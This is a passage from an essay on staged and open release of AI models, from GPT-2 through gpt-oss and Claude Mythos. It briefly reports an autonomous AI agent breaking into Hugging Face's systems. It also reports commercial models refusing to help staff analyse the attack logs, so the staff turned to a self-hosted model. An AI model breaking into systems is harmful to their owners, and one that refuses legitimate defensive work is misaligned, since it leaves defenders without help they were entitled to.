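- Utility is whether its features suit them, such as the languages it handles or the length of text it accepts. How well it performs a task is a separate matter.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how a model can be widely available but much less accessible. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download it, but its 405 billion parameters fill 405 gigabytes of memory even at a reduced precision of one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip, then a standard choice for this work, has 80 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight chips, which cost about $25,000 each in early 2025, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision of two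 bytes per parameter, and with room for the longest permitted input, the model needed 12 chips, or $300,000. Fully fine-tuning it took 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 chips costing roughly $1 million.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and paid for the hardware to run it, so people could use the model by typing into a text box. This made it more accessible to most of them than a model with open weights.

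The $200,000 was the price of owning the hardware and running Llama privately, with no outside company able to monitor its use or change the version. People could instead rent chips or pay another company to run the open-weight model for them. Paying another company cost about $5 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $16 per million of output, less than the $10 and $30 for GPT-4. Hospitals with confidential records might want to run the model privately, but so might people planning a crime. A high price therefore keeps out some people who would do good and some who would do harm, and the paper describes most of its other variables as similarly affecting both good and harmful uses.

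Free weights are little use to someone who needs a language the model doesn't handle well. In early 2025, the documentation for GPT-4 and for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek v3 listed Bangla, which GPT-2 had handled badly, among their languages. Llama's list of eight languages did not include it. But adding a language also lets abusers who speak it use the model, and companies may have few people who can monitor what they do.

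### Easy interfaces and difficult downloads

The 2019 report warned about easy interfaces. Solaiman gave a later example in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. A man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan. She attributed this to how easy ChatGPT is for non-technical people to use, rather than to anything about the underlying model. The case shows that dangerous people can use a system even when its weights are private. It doesn't show whether he got any information from ChatGPT that he could not have found with a search engine.

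A hosted model can also be inaccessible to people with good reasons to use it. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Commey, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Hugging Face had the equipment and skills to do this, but a small hospital under attack probably would not. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so in 2026 the largest open-weight models were even harder for most people to run than Llama had been.

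Commey also uses a simple model to compare how much withholding weights delays different groups. If people in a group find an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate *λ*, the share still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. Withholding would therefore hold back more of the defenders, as Howard had worried in 2019. But nobody has measured the real rates, and the result does not cover amateur attackers, the people OpenAI had expected staging to hinder. They rarely find substitutes and so gain the most from a public release.

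People who run models at home seem to take a similarly practical view of openness. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that forum members judged a release more by what they could do with it, especially with the weights, than by formal definitions. They knew that many of these models were only partly open and often accepted the reasons.

### Small models and what is left for staging

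In the FAR.AI talk, Solaiman said she had not thought through "broader integration" in 2023. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can build the model into their own products and services, and small models such as DeepSeek's had spread especially widely this way. She had come to see companies as competing to have others build on their models, as well as to make the most powerful ones. Some of DeepSeek's small models could run on a personal computer, which removes most of the hardware barrier that Llama 3.1 405B illustrates.

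The 2025 paper discusses staged release only briefly. Solaiman and colleagues write that it can help people understand threats and trust the release process if the developer sets a time frame for publishing the weights. That condition is stricter than what OpenAI did in 2019 and close to what Zhang had asked for. The paper also mentions staging by licence, as when Alibaba let people use its smaller Qwen2 models freely but put tighter terms on larger ones.

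Alibaba, in its licences, and OpenAI, in its GPT-2 releases, both treated small models as safer to share. This is reasonable if the danger depends mainly on what a model can do. But small models are also the cheapest to run and the easiest to build into other products, so a developer that releases them first starts with the versions the most people can use.

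## What Solaiman and other participants later said staged release achieved

On 8 November 2023, Solaiman complained to a House of Lords committee studying large language models that companies seldom publish how they decide on a release (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A company therefore has almost full control over how it releases a model. She cited BLOOM, which Hugging Face had helped build and document, as an exception, but said the field had no set standard for the process.

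Solaiman did not mention GPT-2, but OpenAI had published its considerations for that model at length, first in the May 2019 update and then in the report she led. If she was right about the industry in 2023, most other developers had not done the same, even those that had become more cautious about what they shared.

Lord Hall asked her whether the law should require safety tests before release. She answered that such tests are necessary but cannot find every risk. For example, nobody will fully understand how language models affect jobs until businesses have used them for some time, so she wanted repeated assessments after release too. Staged release has the same limitation. A few months between GPT-2 models gave OpenAI time to look for spammers, but some harms appear only once a model is widely used.

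Solaiman also had doubts about the tests. She said a popular test of gender bias treats gender as binary and gives only some insight into how a model will behave in a particular setting. She thought no organisation, however large, had all the perspectives it needed to judge its own system, so she favoured outside auditors and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Community college students had done this at the Defcon security conference that August. OpenAI's four university partners had provided outside views in 2019, but OpenAI set the terms.

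She told the committee that researchers feared losing the ability to study social effects, because prompting a model and reading its replies may not be enough to reduce its bias. GPT-2 was better for this research than many later systems because, once OpenAI had published the weights, researchers could examine and alter the model without asking permission.

The committee's chair then raised the main difficulty with publishing weights, which is that other people can fine-tune a model after its developer has tested it, and old versions stay in circulation. Solaiman replied that Hugging Face can take weights down from its platform. She also said every model on the platform came with a model card, a short document that describes the model and its test results. Neither reply fully deals with the problem, because taking weights down doesn't remove the copies people already have, and a model card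 describes the model as it was before anyone else changed it. To her credit, she had told the committee that regulators should treat industry witnesses, including her, with some scepticism.

She had discussed GPT-2 directly eight months earlier, on The Gradient's podcast, in an episode recorded the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. The published outline gives about two and a half minutes to GPT-2 and release strategies. It later lists the difficulty of keeping models closed in practice, norms for release, and "race dynamics", followed by an unhappy face, but it doesn't give her conclusions. The episode's description credits her with starting and leading OpenAI's research on bias and social impact, so the bias tests in the 2019 report may owe more to her than the order of authors suggests. In an interview for the technology company Siili, she said OpenAI had taught her that people who make AI policy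 need to know what the systems can and cannot do.

### Whether other companies adopted the approach

In 2023, MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were using Solaiman's approach for ChatGPT, the new Bing search and LLaMA. This is only loosely true. OpenAI released GPT-2 as a series of increasingly large models, each of which anyone could download. Meta shared several sizes of LLaMA at once, but only with researchers it approved. Microsoft admitted people to the new Bing from a waiting list. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public immediately and kept the model on its own servers.

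The three companies limited the audience or the kind of access, while OpenAI in 2019 had limited the size of the model. The magazine described Solaiman's recommendation more generally, as releasing models in phases to leave time for testing and building safeguards. Bing's waiting list fits that description reasonably well. ChatGPT fits it only if each new version counts as a phase, and by that standard almost any software is released in phases.

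The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026, that gradual release "didn't catch on". It said developers chose instead to test a model, add safeguards and then ship it. The two articles are compatible if the magazine meant caution before wide release and The Decoder meant releasing a series of ever larger models. Caution before wide release did become common, and GPT-2 was an early, famous example, but this is weak evidence of GPT-2's influence because a company might also limit access at first for lack of servers.

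### OpenAI and Brundage disagree about GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a less flattering account of the GPT-2 release in a post called *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. A developer who expects a jump cannot learn much from the weaker systems that come before it, and can only rehearse by treating them as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way.

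It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning how to make each one safe by watching how people use the one before it. It called this iterative deployment and concluded that releasing systems generally helps safety.

Sources quote OpenAI's passage on GPT-2 differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quoted the milder "outsized caution". OpenAI may have edited the post in between, but the argument is the same in both versions.

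Miles Brundage, second author of the 2019 report and by then a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the post but objected to this part. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage argued that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, and that "none of" the caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

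OpenAI's 2019 publications mostly support Brundage's account of the motives. The February announcement was about misuse such as fake news and spam, which people can worry about whatever they think about how AGI will arrive. OpenAI also treated GPT-2 as practice, and when it published the full model, it hoped the release would be "useful to developers of future powerful models". But practising for stronger models makes sense whether they arrive suddenly or gradually, so this only slightly supports OpenAI's later explanation.

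Brundage's "100%" is too strong, though. In February OpenAI had not announced any further steps. It also published weights, which it could not withdraw as it could a hosted model, so it could only decline to publish the next size. Mowshowitz blurred this difference when he defended the 2019 decision, writing that iterative deployment lets a developer test a model while it can still turn the model off, and that this happened with GPT-2. Elsewhere in the post, he distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment and argues that developers can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind.

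Staged release also differed from iterative deployment in a way neither side raised, because OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before it released the first. It could therefore choose the size of each step and let partners test the last model in advance. Under iterative deployment, the next system may not exist yet, and nobody knows how big the step to it will be. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would follow that pattern. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

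### How much OpenAI could have known in 2019

Whether the caution was disproportionate depends partly on whether it is judged only by what could be known at the time. In February 2019 OpenAI had not measured whether readers believed GPT-2's text and did not know how close other groups were to matching the model. It could have worked out, as Howard did within a day, that copying the model was cheap. A fair critic could therefore have said in February that a delay would be short and that OpenAI had not shown it was needed. The EFF made roughly the second criticism.

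The surveys, the months of monitoring and the news that others had copied the model justified ending the delay, but OpenAI had none of this evidence when the delay began. People have since had years to use GPT-2 and far stronger models. Mowshowitz wrote that the full model's effect turned out to be "nothing", and that the worries look silly only in hindsight. His point about hindsight seems right as a judgment of the decision, but no one has measured enough to show that the model had no effect.

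GPT-2 proved mostly harmless, but that is a poor reason to call the delay a mistake, because the decision may still have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time. The better criticism is that OpenAI could have measured more before it made its announcement.

Brundage was more worried about what OpenAI would do next than about its reputation for what it did in 2019. Brundage thought the post required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could slow a release, and called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment works only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. GPT-2 is a weak precedent for that, because OpenAI never set a threshold for stopping and eventually published every size of the model.

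### Clark's second thoughts and Shevlane's study

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had looked back on the release a year before this dispute. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes the main passages. Clark still thought that people who understand a technology can foresee the kinds of harm it will do, but thought they had a poor record of predicting when the harm would come, how widespread it would be and how severe. Clark compared them to traders who are right about a market and go bankrupt before it moves. Willison added that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

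Clark therefore warned against using imagined future risks to justify new government powers, which governments seldom give back. Clark still supported the GPT-2 paper's recommendation that governments monitor how AI spreads and measure what it can do. The warning applies much less to a voluntary delay like GPT-2's, which OpenAI could end as soon as the evidence changed. If forecasts of timing are usually poor, a short, easily reversed delay is one of the more sensible ways to act on them.

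Toby Shevlane studied the release as an outsider in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation. Shevlane drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, and asked how researchers come to consider risk when they share their work. Shevlane used the concept of a knowledge-control regime, a set of rules or customs, such as patents or military secrecy, that determines who may see, use and pass on a piece of knowledge.

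AI researchers mainly publish at conferences and are expected to put their code and models online. They can demand a citation, but they cannot stop anyone from using their ideas. This works well for checking results. Shevlane's concern is that a trained model is also a machine that strangers can run, yet it gets a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because researchers treat it as a scientific object.

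Shevlane argues that staged release depended on coordination within this community, which helps to explain why the delay was so easy to undermine. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen were doing what their field normally rewards when they rebuilt a published system. OpenAI had no authority to stop them and could only try persuasion, as it did with Leahy. Shevlane found some minor successes in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall, with resistance from researchers and their institutions.

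OpenAI relied less on other people's restraint with GPT-3, which it offered through an API. Shevlane describes the computing power needed to copy a model that large as a moat. Shevlane deliberately did not assess how large the risks were, so the dissertation explains why staging was hard to sustain but does not show whether it prevented any harm.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced the plan for what became gpt-oss. He said businesses and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model came out that August in two sizes (Fortune, 2025). Its weights were downloadable, as GPT-2's had been in 2019, but OpenAI released both sizes at once instead of at intervals.

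OpenAI had considered such a release much earlier. In October 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board to propose a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. According to the text of the email, which Willison (2026) published, Altman wanted to release one before the rival company Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

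In 2019 OpenAI had hoped that holding a model back would encourage others to do the same. In this email, Altman hoped to get a similar result by publishing one, with an obvious commercial benefit. The email became public only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which supports Solaiman's complaint to the Lords that outsiders cannot see how companies make these decisions.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes a wider pattern in which companies publish the weights of weaker models and keep their best ones closed. Meta, once a champion of open models, now cites "novel safety concerns" as a reason to do this. The pattern resembles the middle of the GPT-2 release, when the smaller versions were public and the largest was not. But OpenAI had said it might publish the largest version and then did, while companies that follow the newer pattern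 need never publish their best models. The article objects that this practice leaves users dependent on a few firms and their paid services.

### Claude Mythos

The closest recent parallel to GPT-2 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company at first considered too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work. More than 40 others got access to scan important software. The Decoder reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In a test on Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous model.

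At the start, Anthropic published the kind of evidence that the EFF had found missing in February 2019. The comparison with computer security, which the EFF rejected for GPT-2, also fits this case much better, because programmers can repair a flaw in OpenBSD. Giving defenders early access makes sense if they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he expected the caution to be justified this time.

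Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the public version came on 9 June. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 restricts what users can do. The stages therefore differed in audience and safeguards, while GPT-2's had differed in size. Anthropic kept some of the reasoning behind GPT-2's size-based stages, since it had planned to try the new safeguards on a less risky model first.

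Anthropic also kept early access for partners and an interval of about two months. But the partners' main job was to repair software, whereas OpenAI's partners in 2019 had studied the model. Because Anthropic did not publish the weights, it can still tighten the restrictions or withdraw access.

### Stages inside the company

A developer can also add stages before any outsider has the model. In 2025 Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's March post did not mention staged deployment, in which a developer might first give a model to a small group of its own testers and assess the results before widening access. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, had recommended another method, the safety case, to the Lords at the same hearing as Solaiman. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. McDermid traced the idea to serious accidents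 in other industries, such as the Piper Alpha disaster.

Both methods keep the 2019 idea that a developer should gather evidence before letting more people use a model. They can apply it earlier than GPT-2's stages did, since those governed only what the public could download. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued for earlier oversight in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. CSET's *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) summarises her argument that testing before release is not enough because companies also use advanced systems internally.
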